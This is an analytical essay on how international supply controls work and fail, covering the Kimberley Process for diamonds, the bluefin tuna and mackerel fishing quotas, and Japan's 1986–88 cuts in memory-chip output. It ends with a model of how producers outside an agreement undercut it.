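The Kimberley Process defines conflict diamonds as rough diamonds that rebel movements or their allies use to finance wars against legitimate governments. The definition does not cover violence by a government's own forces, so killings by soldiers at Zimbabwe's Marange field did not make its stones conflict diamonds. Thousands of people rushed to Marange to dig after 2006. The army took over the field in late 2008, and Human Rights Watch reported that soldiers had killed more than 200 people.

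The Kimberley Process could still act on smuggling and poor controls, which broke its minimum standards. In November 2009 participants agreed on a plan with Zimbabwe under which a monitor had to approve exports from the field. After two years of argument, they allowed the exports in November 2011. Global Witness, which had helped create the scheme, left the next month, arguing that buyers still could not tell whether their diamonds had paid for violence. In 2025 Zimbabwe mined 4.2 million carats of diamonds worth $102 million, which it can export certified as conflict-free.

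The Central African Republic fitted the definition much better. Rebels who had exploited its diamonds overthrew the government in 2013, and that June the Kimberley Process banned the country's diamond exports. In 2016 it began allowing exports from areas that the government controlled and where rebels had no influence. Only eight districts had qualified by 2019, and most mining areas remained under the ban until participants lifted it in November 2024.

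The research institute IPIS, in *Kimberley Process lifts conflict diamonds embargo on the Central African Republic*, concludes that the embargo stopped neither smuggling nor the financing of armed groups. Traders paid miners less because of the risk attached to their stones. Many miners switched to gold, which was not under sanctions and increasingly funded the conflict. The Kimberley Process had no budget to help the government regain control of the mines. IPIS belongs to the scheme's civil society coalition and opposed the way participants lifted the embargo, but its account of the smuggling is consistent with the scheme's limited power inside a country.

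IPIS also warned that legal exports would now rise sharply, making it easier to hide stones from elsewhere among them. Production figures show why this would be hard to detect. Between the first and second halves of 2025, the country's reported output rose from 42,000 to 71,000 carats, while the average value fell from $203 to $92 a carat. Poorer fields may have reopened, but traders may also have understated values or brought in cheap stones from abroad.

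SAnews' *Kimberly Process reforms to curb conflict diamond trade* (2013) reports that a South African minister said 99 per cent of traded diamonds were free of conflict. That figure is weak evidence of the scheme's success, because it includes Marange's diamonds as free of conflict and because the wars in Angola and Sierra Leone had ended in 2002, before the scheme began.

### Two words about state actors

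Participants had failed to widen the definition of conflict diamonds in 2019 and 2022. In 2025 African governments proposed adding violence by militias, mercenaries, criminal networks and private security companies. At the annual meeting in Dubai that November, 30 countries supported the change, including every African country present, according to JCK's *Kimberley Process Meeting Ends With "Everybody Frustrated"* (2025). The European Union, Britain, Canada, Australia, Switzerland and Ukraine rejected it because it left out violence by "state actors". The African countries said including states would threaten their sovereignty.

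The disagreement was largely about Russia, which mined 32 per cent of the world's diamonds in 2025. Its stones would still have counted as conflict-free under the proposed definition. The European Union's diplomatic service (EEAS) complained in *Kimberley Process* (2025) that participants could not even discuss how Russian diamonds were financing the war in Ukraine. Hans Merket, an IPIS researcher, told JCK that everyone had known from the start that the reform was a lost cause, but Feriel Zerouki, then president of the World Diamond Council, said they had come "extremely close".

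Merket's view fits the two sides' positions better. Russia would not accept a definition that covered its own army, and the European Union would not renew a guarantee for Russian stones, on which the Group of Seven rich democracies had already imposed its own sanctions. Expelling Russia would also have needed a consensus, and would have left a third of world production outside the scheme.

The participants in Dubai also failed to choose a chair for 2026. India later took the post and hosted the next annual meeting in New Delhi, which began on 30 November and was due to end on 4 December. IDEX Online's *WDC Chief* reports that VanderLinden told the opening session, "We need a decision on two words."

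### One company and sixty participants

De Beers could cut a mine's quota or lower the price of one grade of stone on its own. Because it held the diamonds in its own vaults, it knew what was for sale in most of the market. The Kimberley Process relies on governments' declarations and can punish a participant only if all the others agree.

But to keep control, De Beers had to buy more stones or accept a lower price each time a new mine opened outside the channel, and it stopped when this became too expensive. Kimberley Process participants press outsiders to comply by refusing to trade with them, and they lose little business by doing so as long as nearly every country belongs. The scheme also holds no stock, so falling diamond prices have not threatened it as they have De Beers.

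Better certificates would fix only some of the Kimberley Process's problems. In November 2026 the United Arab Emirates issued its first digital certificate for an actual shipment, with a code that lets the importing authority check that it is genuine, according to Al Bayan's *الإمارات تُطلق أول شهادة ذكية للماس الخام* (2026). The code makes forgery harder, but information about the stones' origin still depends on the government that first exported them.

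A few importers could enforce much stricter checks, as the United States did for coffee, because India received 40 per cent of the world's rough diamond imports by weight in 2025 and the United Arab Emirates 35 per cent. But the American government had political reasons to bear the cost, whereas India and the Emirates would lose business by turning parcels away. India's diamond industry supports more than 1.5 million livelihoods, according to ANI's *India Strengthens Global Trade While Hosting Kimberley Process Event* (2026), and Dubai earns its income from the volume of stones passing through.

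## Fishing quotas and illegal catch

Fishing treaties limit the catch, whereas diamond certificates do not limit how much anyone mines. Some of these treaties also use certificates to enforce the limit. The limits are meant to preserve a shared stock of fish, not to raise the price, but governments still bargain over shares and are tempted to exceed them, much as they do in oil or tin.

Restraint is harder with fish than with oil in one respect, because a neighbour may catch the fish that a country leaves in the sea, while oil left in the ground still belongs to the country. Suppose that a tonne of young fish, left alone for two years, would add 1.5 tonnes to the later catch. A country with the stock to itself would wait, but a country with a fifth of the quota would get back only 0.3 tonnes for the tonne it gave up, so it would have little reason to wait.

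### Setting and dividing the catch

States that fish the same waters set limits through regional fisheries bodies. The International Commission for the Conservation of Atlantic Tunas (ICCAT) has 55 members. The North-East Atlantic Fisheries Commission (NEAFC) has six: the European Union, Britain, Iceland, Norway, Russia, and Denmark on behalf of the Faroe Islands and Greenland. NEAFC regulates fishing in international waters, while the coastal states negotiate separately over stocks such as mackerel that also live in their own waters.

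Scientists first estimate the size of the stock and advise how much boats can take. For mackerel, the International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES) does this. Its advice for 2026 was meant to give an even chance that the spawning stock would be back above its danger limit in 2027 (ICES 2025). Governments then agree on a total allowable catch and divide it into national quotas, usually according to past catches. Under ICCAT's early limits on eastern bluefin tuna, each country was to cut its catch by 25 per cent from its 1993 or 1994 level, whichever was higher, by the end of 1998, according to a document prepared for a 2010 meeting of CITES, the treaty on trade in endangered species.

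In 2022 ICCAT adopted what NOAA Fisheries, the American fisheries agency, calls a management procedure for bluefin. Members agree in advance on a rule for setting the total catch limit, so each new round of talks is mainly about how to divide it.

If a member of a fisheries body formally objects to a measure before the deadline, the measure generally binds only the other members. These bodies therefore try to get every member to agree. The bluefin decision of November 2025 needed the approval of all 55 members, according to National Fisherman's *US secures record bluefin tuna quota increase*.

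### Bluefin tuna

In 1996 countries reported catching more than 50,000 tonnes of bluefin tuna in the eastern Atlantic and Mediterranean. Reported catches then fell to about the level of the quotas, reaching 30,650 tonnes in 2006. ICCAT's *Report of the 2008 Atlantic Bluefin Tuna Stock Assessment Session* (2008) shows that its scientists did not believe the decline was real. They thought the true catch in the Mediterranean alone was probably more than 43,000 tonnes a year, against about 24,000 reported. Members had sent in only about 15 per cent of the 2007 figures on time, so for that year the scientists used import data and the catches members had declared to ICCAT's compliance committee.

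Purse seiners, boats that surround a whole school with a net, had begun catching live tuna and towing them to farms to be fattened in cages. Farms took in 200 tonnes in 1997 and an estimated 20,000 to 25,000 tonnes a year from 2003. *Race for the last bluefin*, a report by the campaign group WWF, found that the purse seine fleet had grown until it could catch twice the yearly limit for all types of fishing. It also found that ICCAT had given extra quota to countries that claimed to have caught less than their share in earlier years, even though some were widely known to underreport, so a country could gain quota by hiding some of its catch.

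ICCAT's scientists tried to estimate the catch from imports by Japan and other buyers. Tuna gain weight in their cages, so the scientists had to subtract that growth. They had previously assumed a gain of 25 per cent over six months, but new samples suggested 14.5 per cent. For every 10,000 tonnes of farmed fish sold, that change raises the estimated wild catch from 8,000 tonnes to about 8,700. They estimated underreporting at 1,000 to 7,000 tonnes a year, depending on the year and the growth rate. Their method left out tuna eaten in the producing countries, so the true figure was probably higher. ICCAT's estimate of unreported catch for 2006 was 19,400 tonnes, or 39 per cent of the total.

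The 15-year recovery plan began in 2007. At first ICCAT's scientists thought it unlikely to succeed, because it depended on nearly perfect enforcement and on enough young fish surviving. ICCAT then tightened it, cutting the eastern quota from 28,500 tonnes in 2008 to 12,900 in 2011. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Mind the Gap* (2011) reports that the 2010 quota was the first to fall within the range of scientific advice. ICCAT also put observers on purse seiners and at farms, and required countries with too many boats to reduce their fleets. A CITES proposal to ban international trade in the species, which governments rejected in March 2010, probably made members more willing to accept these measures.

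ICCAT (2007) also adopted a documentation scheme to identify the origin of any bluefin tuna. Documents had to accompany every fish from the boat through the farm to the market, and, as with coffee, importing countries could turn away goods without them. Nearly all the reported Mediterranean catch was exported, mainly to Japan, so checks at a few borders covered most of the trade.

Researchers disagreed about how quickly illegal fishing declined. *Trade-Based Estimation of Bluefin Tuna Catches in the Eastern Atlantic and Mediterranean* (Gagern, van den Bergh and Sumaila, 2013) compared trade records with quotas and disputed the official view that overfishing had ended after 2007. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Illegal Bluefin* (2012) reports this work's finding that the catch exceeded the quotas by 62 per cent, or about 112,000 tonnes, between 2005 and 2011, and by 77 per cent between 2008 and 2011.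 The official stock assessment of 2012 assumed no illegal catch after 2007, so it may have overstated the early recovery.

The rising percentage is misleading, however, because the quotas were shrinking. Quotas for 2008 to 2011 totalled about 77,000 tonnes, so an excess of 77 per cent was roughly 15,000 tonnes a year, down from 18,000 in 2005 to 2007. On these figures, illegal fishing declined a little and the total catch fell by about a third.

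The estimated catch also shifted towards older fish. *Review of the Catch and Catch-at-Age Estimation for the E-BFT Catch Inflated* (Ortiz, Kimoto and colleagues, 2022) gives ICCAT's estimates of the number of tuna caught at each age. From 2008, these estimates no longer include an allowance for hidden catch. Between 2008 and 2011, the total fell from about 440,000 fish to 102,000, and the number aged three or under fell from 184,000 to 13,000. Some crews may have hidden undersized fish, but the change is so large that much of it is probably real.

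By 2025 the spawning stock was at its highest since the 1960s, according to *Status Assessment 2025* (2025) from OSPAR, which administers the treaty protecting the north-east Atlantic. The reported eastern catch in 2024 was 39,426 tonnes, just under the limit of 40,570. ICCAT estimated fishing pressure at 81 per cent of its reference level, with an uncertainty range of 48 to 162 per cent. The plan can't explain the whole recovery, because recovery also depends on how many young fish survive, but the stock could hardly have grown this much if boats had kept taking 50,000 tonnes a year.

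Success has brought back some of the old pressures. ICCAT (2025) raised the eastern limit by 19.3 per cent, to 48,403 tonnes a year for 2026 to 2028, and the western limit by 13 per cent, to 3,081.6 tonnes. The EU's fleet is growing again along with its quota, although ICCAT (2026) still reviews each country's fishing plan and caps the unused quota a country can carry over at 5 per cent. The United States intends to count only commercial catches against its western quota and to report recreational catches separately. The EU has objected that scientists calculated the limit for all fish killed, including those caught for sport.

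### Mackerel

Mackerel has been overfished openly, whereas bluefin boats hid their excess catch. The coastal states usually agreed on a total catch in line with the scientific advice but not on how to share it. Each then set its own quota, and the quotas added up to more than the total. As a result, catches exceeded the advice by an average of 39 per cent over 15 years, according to the Marine Stewardship Council's *Mackerel supplies under threat as new scientific advice recommends 77% cut*. WeAreAquaculture's *North East Atlantic mackerel stock at lowest level in 20 years* reports that catches have been too high in every year but one since 1998.

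| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific advice (tonnes) | 576,958 | 174,357 | 352,938 |
| Total adopted (tonnes) | 576,958 | 299,010, by four parties only | 352,900 |
| Agreement on shares | None | Between the same four parties | None by late October 2026 |

Quotas are hard to agree on partly because the baselines no longer match where the fish are. As the sea warms, mackerel move between national waters, and a country that finds more of them off its coast wants a larger share. Countries that have fished them for longer cite their past catches to defend their own shares.

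ICES advised a catch for 2026 that was 70 per cent below its previous advice, because the stock had shrunk below its danger limit and a review had changed the scientists' view of it. The new advice was 77 per cent below recent catches, which implies that boats had been taking about 758,000 tonnes, nearly a third more than the total agreed for 2025. Saving Seafood (2025) reports that members at NEAFC's November 2025 meeting opposed a limit that followed the new advice.

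The next month Britain, Norway, the Faroe Islands and Iceland made their own deal. According to the UK government's *Agreed record of fisheries consultations*, Britain gets 30.55 per cent of the total, Norway 26.4, the Faroes 12 and Iceland 10.5. They based these shares on a total of 299,010 tonnes, 71 per cent above the main ICES advice, though they described it as consistent with a sustainable long-term yield. The EU, outside the deal, used a provisional total of 156,921 tonnes for the first half of the year.

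The four shares leave 20.55 per cent for everyone else. World Fishing reports that the deal would reduce the combined quotas of all the coastal states from almost 118 per cent of the total to about 107.5 per cent. That figure appears to exclude Russia, which set itself a quota of another 22.5 per cent, or 67,548 tonnes. Together the quotas would come to about 130 per cent of a total that was already well above the scientific advice. Even allowing for the EU's lower figure, the parties had set themselves quotas of roughly twice the catch that scientists recommended.

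Talks on a wider deal failed in March 2026. In June the other NEAFC members voted to limit Russia to 1,495 tonnes of mackerel in international waters, as Perishable News' *The European Commission Welcomes NEAFC Measures on Mackerel* (2026) reports. Russia objected, but the measure also forbids the other members to refuel Russian boats that exceed the limit or to take fish from them at sea, and they can apply those bans without Russia's consent. The EU, Britain and Iceland also closed their ports to boats carrying the excess, and the EU had turned some away by the time the measure took effect on 28 August, according to The Brussels Times' *EU-led restrictions slash Russian mackerel catch limits in tough new crackdown* (2026).

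The European Commission blames Russia in particular for the overfishing. Russia's share is almost five times what it was in 2004, but the coastal states' own quotas already exceeded the total without Russia's. The other members are not united. According to the Russian trade news site Fishnews, a record of their October talks lists 8,080 tonnes of mackerel quota that the Faroes transferred to Russia. Local.fo's *Rising catch quotas offer potential boon for Faroese pelagic fleet* reports that the Faroese government plans to keep negotiating with Russia every year.

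ICES doubled the catch it recommended for 2027 after finding the spawning stock back above its danger limit. In London on 20–22 October, the EU, Britain, Norway, Iceland, the Faroes and Greenland accepted the new total but again postponed deciding how to divide it. If the parties together claimed 130 per cent of the total again, they could take about 459,000 tonnes.

### Estimating illegal catch

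*Estimating the Worldwide Extent of Illegal Fishing* (Agnew, Pearce and colleagues, 2009) contains the first worldwide estimate of illegal and unreported catch. The researchers collected studies of 292 fisheries, which supplied 46 per cent of the reported world catch, and set an upper and a lower limit for the illegal and unreported catch in each. Their sources included patrol records, trade data, stock surveys and expert opinion. For 2000 to 2003, they put the total for these fisheries at 5.1 to 12 million tonnes a year. They then scaled this up to 11 to 26 million tonnes a year for the whole world, worth $10 billion to $23.5 billion.

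The scaling assumes that illegal fishing was as common in unstudied fisheries as in studied ones. More than a quarter of the illegal catch in the sample came from the north-west Pacific, where Agnew and colleagues had less confidence in their figures. They also found more illegal fishing in countries with weaker government, and differences in government explained about 40 per cent of the variation. This link is plausible, but experts who know a country is badly governed may assume it has more illegal fishing, which would build some of the correlation into the data.

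The newest global estimate is lower. *Casting light on the workings of illegal fishing markets* (Le Billon, Ladefoged and Sumaila, 2026) estimates that 8.4 to 15.4 million tonnes a year, worth $6.2 billion to $12.2 billion, entered illicit trade between 2015 and 2019. The estimate assumes that a certain share of reconstructed unreported catches reached illegal markets. It does not prove that illegal fishing has declined, because Agnew and colleagues measured something different. A similar calculation for 2005 to 2014 gave 7.7 to 14 million tonnes, slightly less than for the later years.

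Local estimates can be more precise. *Estimating illegal fishing from enforcement officers* (Donlan, Wilcox and colleagues, 2020) used structured surveys of Chilean inspectors to estimate illegal activity in 20 fisheries that supply about 70 per cent of the country's landings. Inspectors know their own ports well, but they may underestimate offences at sea or in places they rarely visit.

### What happens at the port and the market

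There is some of the best evidence for port controls changing what crews do. The Port State Measures Agreement, which has 84 parties, requires governments to stop foreign boats involved in illegal fishing from using their ports. The before-and-after figures come from similar, earlier controls. When NEAFC's members began coordinating port checks, illegal and unreported cod catches in the Barents Sea fell from 50 to 20 per cent of the reported catch, according to Agnew and colleagues. A boat that one member turned away could not simply land its fish in another member's port. Illegal fishing in the Antarctic, mainly for toothfish, fell from 33,700 tonnes in 1996/97 to 3,600 tonnes ten years later, after governments combined several measures.

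Crews can keep their catch away from strict ports by moving it to a refrigerated cargo ship at sea. Le Billon and colleagues report that boats suspected of illegal fishing are more likely to visit ports with strict inspections after meeting such a ship, which suggests that they have already unloaded the suspicious fish. High-risk cargo ships tend to choose ports with weak controls. NEAFC bans ships from taking excess mackerel from Russian boats, but the ban does not bind Russian cargo ships. The European Commission counts more than 100 transfers a year by Russian vessels in the area without proper monitoring.

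Satellite tracking mostly records how boats move, and even a perfect track would not show how many fish a boat caught. Fishing boats carry transponders much like those on oil tankers, and some crews switch them off. Radar images from 2017 to 2021 showed at least 28,800 fishing vessels longer than 15 metres at sea at any moment, but only about a quarter were publicly trackable by their transponder signals. Many of the others may have been fishing legally.

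Detection also deters little if the penalty is small. Le Billon and colleagues cite a 2006 calculation that fines would have to be 24 times higher to make illegal fishing unprofitable if authorities caught 20 per cent of offenders, and 74 to 173 times higher if they caught 5 to 10 per cent. In the 1990s, some toothfish operators abandoned a captured ship and bought another.

After trade documents are introduced, estimates of unreported catch can fall by more than the unreported catch itself. Agnew and colleagues credit ICCAT's early documents with a large reduction in unreported tuna in the central Atlantic. But they also say that their figures for the western part of that region fell because the upper estimate of unreported tuna came down, so some of the apparent improvement may be due to better information. In the eastern bluefin fishery, ICCAT introduced documents together with lower quotas,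 observers and a smaller fleet, so the effect of the documents is hard to isolate.

The World Trade Organization's agreement on fisheries subsidies, adopted in 2022 and in force since September 2025, bans subsidies for illegal fishing and restricts them for overfished stocks. Subsidies for fuel and new boats help create fleets too large for their quotas, as in the Mediterranean in the 2000s, so the agreement could reduce the pressure to cheat. Le Billon and colleagues consider its implementation uncertain.

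These measures were designed mainly for illegal fish, but most of the excess mackerel is caught legally under some country's quota. All the mackerel, herring and blue whiting fisheries in the north-east Atlantic have lost the Marine Stewardship Council's sustainability label, and a group of 58 companies that trade in these fish has called on the governments to agree on shares. The governments had still not reached a deal by the end of the London talks.

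## Japan's guided cuts in memory chip output after 1986

In early 1987, to keep a promise to the United States about prices, Japan's government asked the country's chip makers to cut output by almost a third. The chip makers never had formal quotas like those of the fishing states, but this episode is the closest precedent for an international limit on chip production.

The main product was DRAM, the chip that holds the data a computer is working on. *Trade Politics and the Semiconductor Industry* (Irwin 1996) explains why DRAM makers were prone to price wars. Different companies' DRAM is almost perfectly interchangeable, so buyers choose by price. Research and factories are expensive but each extra chip costs little to make, so in a slump a company still gains by selling far below its average cost. A new generation of chips also arrived every three or four years, leaving little time to recover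 the investment.

Japanese companies raised their share of the world DRAM market from under 30 per cent in 1978 to 75 per cent in 1986, while the American share fell from 70 to 20 per cent. By the end of 1985, after a worldwide slump, Micron and Texas Instruments were the only American companies still making DRAM for sale to others.

### A promise about prices

The United States and Japan had argued about chips since 1959, when American transistor makers asked for protection from cheap Japanese imports on national security grounds (Flamm 1993, *Semiconductor Dependency and Strategic Trade Policy*). In 1985 American companies accused their Japanese rivals of dumping, here meaning selling below the American government's estimate of a fair price based on cost. In March 1986 the Commerce Department provisionally set duties averaging about 40 per cent on the newer types of DRAM. Irwin doubts that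 the Japanese companies were losing money on their American sales. The only one that supplied verifiable profit figures for an older type of DRAM had made more than the 8 per cent profit that American law treated as a minimum.

Japan avoided the duties by signing an agreement in September 1986. Every quarter, the US Commerce Department would calculate a minimum price for each Japanese company's exports to the United States, based on that company's costs. Japan promised only to monitor costs and prices on exports to other countries "in order to prevent dumping". Japan had earlier offered a price floor for the United States alone, but the American chip industry refused because Japanese companies could still have undersold American ones elsewhere.

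In a secret letter, Japan also recognized the American industry's expectation that foreign companies would supply slightly more than 20 per cent of the Japanese market within five years, up from 8.5 per cent. The two governments later disagreed about whether this was a commitment.

The agreement set no limit on output, though both governments promised not to encourage excessive growth in capacity. But Japan had also promised to raise prices in a market with too many chips, which it could hardly do unless its companies sold less.

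### How the ministry cut output

The Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) guided the production cuts but had no legal power to order them. GATT's *Japan* (1988), the panel report on a later European Community complaint about MITI's methods, describes those methods in detail. Every quarter, MITI surveyed chip makers and users, published a forecast of supply and demand, and told the makers that it expected their output to follow the forecast. It did not set individual company quotas, and companies would have broken Japanese competition law by agreeing on volumes among themselves.

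MITI also collected each company's costs and export prices. An exporter that reported false prices risked a fine or up to six months in prison. Japan already required export licences for chips to keep technology from communist countries, and from November 1986 MITI used the applications to check prices. In January 1987 it lowered the licence threshold from shipments worth 1 million yen to those worth 50,000, because some exporters had been splitting their contracts to stay under the limit. Some licences then took months. Japan said it had never refused one because of the price, but Irwin notes that a company that did not cooperate could face unexpected delays.

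At first many companies ignored the ministry. The first American minimum prices relied on old production data, and by late September 1986 the American price of a 256-kilobit chip had almost doubled, while the European price fell. As with coffee, the controls created a price gap that made smuggling profitable. Traders reportedly bought chips in Asia, flew them to Canada or Mexico and smuggled them over the American border. A car boot could hold about 25,000 chips, so a $2 price gap was worth $50,000 a trip.

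In February 1987 MITI asked for first-quarter production 23 per cent below that of the last quarter of 1986, and in March it asked for second-quarter production 32 per cent below the same level. These figures come from a paper that Japan gave the American government in April to show how much it had done. Irwin puts the February request at 10 per cent, so Japan may have chosen a measure that made the cut look larger. If Japanese companies had cut their DRAM output by the full 32 per cent, they would have removed about a quarter of the world's supply.

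MITI had few companies to watch, and in March 1987 its minister called the heads of the ten largest to an emergency meeting. The ministry also knew the costs and prices that these companies hid from one another. Japan told the panel that MITI's monitoring "helped to stamp out suspicion among companies that others were cheating". The ministry was providing the kind of inspection that Stigler had argued sellers need to make quotas work.

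### The American tariffs

The American government decided in early 1987 that Japan was not complying. The foreign share of the Japanese market had barely moved, and Japanese chips were still cheap in Asia. According to Irwin, the Central Intelligence Agency lured sales agents of the Japanese maker Oki into selling DRAM in Hong Kong below the American minimum price, and American officials showed the invoices to Japanese negotiators.

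On 17 April 1987 President Reagan imposed 100 per cent tariffs on $300 million worth of Japanese computers, televisions and power tools. The administration attributed $135 million to dumping in other countries and $165 million to the lack of progress in the Japanese market. It chose products made by the main chip companies, such as NEC, Toshiba and Hitachi, so a company that undercut the others on chips now risked its sales of other goods.

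The tariffs could not single out the companies that cheated, but MITI had the information to do so. Irwin reports that the companies followed MITI's directives more closely after April, and that some of its officials were said to be secretly pleased. The United States lifted $51 million of the tariffs in June and another $84 million in November, once it judged that dumping in other countries had stopped. It kept the remaining $165 million until 1991.

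The American chip industry wanted higher prices but objected to the production cuts, which it said created artificial shortages. Clyde Prestowitz, who had worked on the dispute at the Commerce Department, later wrote that the American demands amounted to asking Japan for "a government-led cartel".

### The GATT ruling

The European Community argued that only an importing country could decide whether to act against cheap imports, and that Japan and the United States had raised prices for European chip users without their consent. Hong Kong, Singapore and Brazil also reported higher prices. In Singapore, the price of a DRAM rose from $1.80 before the agreement to $2.70 or more, and deliveries that used to take four to six weeks could take three months.

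Japan replied that MITI had only monitored prices and made requests that companies were free to ignore. But Japan had told Washington that it "exercised administrative guidance to achieve production cutbacks". The GATT panel asked whether companies had sufficient reason to obey the requests and whether the restraint depended essentially on the government. It concluded that both were true, and in March 1988 found that the system amounted to an export restriction prohibited by GATT, even though no law required companies to comply. The panel also ruled against the delays in issuing export licences, but found no proof that Japan was favouring American chips over other foreign ones in its home market.

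The panel condemned the system as a whole for restricting exports sold below cost. It treated the production forecasts as supporting that system and did not rule on whether a government could guide output for other reasons.

GATT's council adopted the report on 4 May 1988 (Raghavan 1988, *Semi-Conductor Panel Report Adopted, But*). Japan kept monitoring export prices after the ruling. MITI had already separated its price checks from export licensing, and in March 1989 Japan said it would collect prices only after the chips had left the country (Raghavan 1989, *Japan Modifies Microchip Export Monitoring*). The European Community had objected to others raising its chip prices, but that year it made its own agreement with Japan, which set minimum prices for chips sold in Europe.

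### Who gained and who paid

The American price of a 256K DRAM chip rose from about $2.20 at the end of 1986 to $3.50 at the end of 1988, although DRAM prices normally fall steeply as a generation ages. Market analysts estimated that Japanese companies made $1.2 billion in 1988 from the next generation alone, the 1M chip. Micron's sales rose sixfold between 1986 and 1988, and Texas Instruments earned as much as 60 per cent of its 1988 profits from DRAM.

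Irwin cites a rough calculation that American buyers lost $1.2 billion under the agreement, while American chip makers gained $260 million and foreign ones gained $835 million. By the same calculation, the agreement accounted for about 2,300 American chip jobs, or more than $500,000 in buyers' losses per job. Another estimate was that one job was lost in computer making for every job saved in DRAM.

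Baldwin (1994), in *The impact of the 1986 US-Japan semiconductor agreement*, also concludes that the price floor did more harm to American industry than to Japanese industry. Chip makers' costs fall as they gain experience, but the floor did not allow for this. It guaranteed unusually high profits to memory makers, about 90 per cent of which were Japanese by his count. The floor did not apply in Japan, so Japanese computer makers could buy chips more cheaply than their foreign rivals.

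Reason's *When the Chips Are Down* reports the economist Kenneth Flamm's estimate that the agreement added more than $100 to the price of a $600 personal computer. Based on Irwin's prices, the increase would be about $42 for a computer with one megabyte of memory, which needed 32 of the 256K chips at an extra $1.30 each. Flamm's figure may be higher because it compares actual prices with the lower ones that chips would have reached without the agreement, or because it includes the higher prices that buyers without long-term contracts paid.

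Computer makers were slow to organize against the agreement. IBM, Hewlett-Packard and Tandem founded a lobby group in 1989, and its pressure led the two governments to drop the price floors when they renewed the agreement in 1991. The governments kept the target for foreign companies' share of the Japanese market, and those companies briefly reached it at the end of 1992.

### What caused the shortage of 1988?

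Irwin, who worked for the president's economic advisers in 1986 and 1987, attributes the shortage mainly to a boom in demand for computers. He considers MITI's cuts a secondary cause, because by then they had also affected decisions to invest in new capacity.

The case for MITI's influence is stronger for 1987. These are contract prices in Europe, which the American government gave to the GATT panel:

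| Date | Price of a 256K DRAM | Recent events |
|---|---|---|
| 29 August 1986 | $2.50 | Negotiators had agreed on terms in July |
| 8 December 1986 | $1.75 | Surplus Japanese chips were reaching other markets |
| 6 April 1987 | $1.90 | MITI had asked for two rounds of cuts |
| 15 June 1987 | $2.50 | The United States had imposed tariffs |
| 5 October 1987 | $2.75 | The cuts had been under way for months |

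The price rose by almost a third in the ten weeks after 6 April. The timing fits the guidance and the tariffs well, though rising demand may have contributed. Japan's figures for its exports to Europe, in yen, show no clear increase over the same period, and the panel found only "some evidence" that export prices had risen.

The cuts of early 1987 cannot by themselves explain a shortage in late 1988, because companies could have restarted idle production lines when demand recovered. If MITI's guidance had much effect by then, it must have reduced investment, or the companies must have kept limiting output.

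MITI tried to limit investment. But American chip makers, which it did not control, also cut their capital spending by 32 per cent between 1985 and 1987, according to census figures in Irwin's study. The figures cover all types of chip, not just memory, but they suggest that the slump of 1985 would have discouraged new factories in Japan even without MITI's guidance.

There is better evidence that companies were holding back output. Long-term supply prices in Japan hardly changed while American prices soared, which is odd if a worldwide shortage was the only cause. The agreement also covered EPROMs, another type of memory chip, but their prices did not jump in 1988. Japanese companies had a much smaller share of that market, and several American makers had never left it. When MITI began to intervene less in 1989, American DRAM prices stayed well above the official minimum, so the price floor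 was no longer keeping them high.

Japanese makers may have learned from MITI's guidance how to limit supply without it. Flamm, quoted by Irwin, observed that before 1986 the makers seem to have coordinated restraint successfully only after officials and politicians intervened in a trade dispute. Irwin offers a more innocent explanation for some of the shortage in America, that Japanese companies served their long-standing customers first.

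The boom was therefore probably the largest cause, but it raised prices so much because a few companies controlled most of the supply and a government had recently helped them limit it. There is too little evidence to say how much of the increase each cause accounts for.

### Samsung and the other Korean makers

The high prices also benefited companies that had made no commitments. Irwin says the prices accelerated the entry of three South Korean companies, Samsung, Goldstar and Hyundai, into DRAM. American companies had less interest in returning to DRAM. Six of them and IBM backed a joint venture called U.S. Memories in 1989, but it collapsed in January 1990 because other large computer makers would not commit to buying its chips.

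By April 1992 Micron was accusing the Korean companies of dumping, as it had accused the Japanese seven years earlier. South Korea offered an agreement modelled on Japan's, including export price monitoring and more purchases of American chips. Micron opposed it, expecting high duties instead, and the American government did not pursue the offer. The provisional duty on Samsung was 87 per cent, but the final duty was 0.74 per cent after the company supplied its actual costs.

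Samsung soon overtook Toshiba as the world's largest DRAM maker. Japanese companies kept more than 70 per cent of the market until around 1990, but their share later fell to about 10 per cent. The agreement probably explains only a small part of that decline. It helped the Korean companies earn money in the late 1980s, but the price floors ended in 1991, and Samsung gained its clearest advantage with the 64M chip, several generations later.

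## Supply from producers outside the agreement

While Japanese companies limited their supply of memory chips, three Korean makers were free to sell as many as they could produce. Outside producers like these take a growing share of the market and raise their output when the price goes up. Both reduce what the members of a quota can achieve by cutting output.

### How outside supply weakens a cut

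Suppose buyers take 100 units in all, and members of the agreement supply a share *s* of them. When the price rises by 1 per cent, buyers reduce their purchases by *e* per cent (the elasticity of demand) and outsiders raise their output by *g* per cent (the elasticity of outside supply).

A 1 per cent price rise then has two effects on the members. Buyers take *e* units fewer, and outsiders, who produce 100(1 − *s*) units, supply (1 − *s*)*g* units more. The members lose both amounts from sales of 100*s* units, so as a percentage of their own sales they lose

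(e + (1 − s)g) / s

This is the elasticity of demand that the members face, which is the percentage by which they must cut their output to raise the price by 1 per cent.

| | At the start | Years later |
|---|---|---|
| Members' share (*s*) | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Elasticity of demand (*e*) | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Elasticity of outside supply (*g*) | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Elasticity the members face | 0.4 | 2.2 |
| Price rise from a 10 per cent cut by members | about 25% | about 4.5% |
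| Change in members' revenue | about +12.5% | about −6% |

When the elasticity of demand they face is well above 1, as in the second column, the members earn less by cutting output than by doing nothing, unless they save enough in production costs to make up the difference.

None of the three changes would do this alone. Starting from the first column, the lower share by itself would reduce the price rise from 25 to 14 per cent, the higher *e* to 13 per cent and the higher *g* to 16 per cent. The changes compound because outsiders' response affects the price more when they supply half the market.

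All three numbers tend to become less favorable to the members over time. Buyers can do little about a high price until they replace their equipment or redesign their products, so *e* rises with time. *The rise and collapse of international supply management*, the World Bank's history of such schemes, notes that growth in oil demand never fully recovered from the price rises of the 1970s. Outsiders can at first only get more from their existing mines or trees, but later they open new mines, as Brazil did in tin, or plant new trees, so *g* rises too. The members' share falls as a result, and it falls further each time they cut output to defend the price. Outsiders can also gain share without responding to the world price. European sugar growers had a guaranteed price, so their *g* was close to zero, but their exports grew anyway.

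Outsiders selling an exhaustible resource also choose when to sell it. *When OPEC Leads and the Fringe Follows* (Benchekroun, Elgersma and colleagues, 2026) models a cartel whose oil is cheap to extract, facing many small producers whose oil is expensive to extract. If the cartel holds back supply, the small producers sell from the start instead of waiting until the cheap oil runs out, and in some cases the cartel earns less than it would have under competition.

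### Rubber, 1922 to 1928

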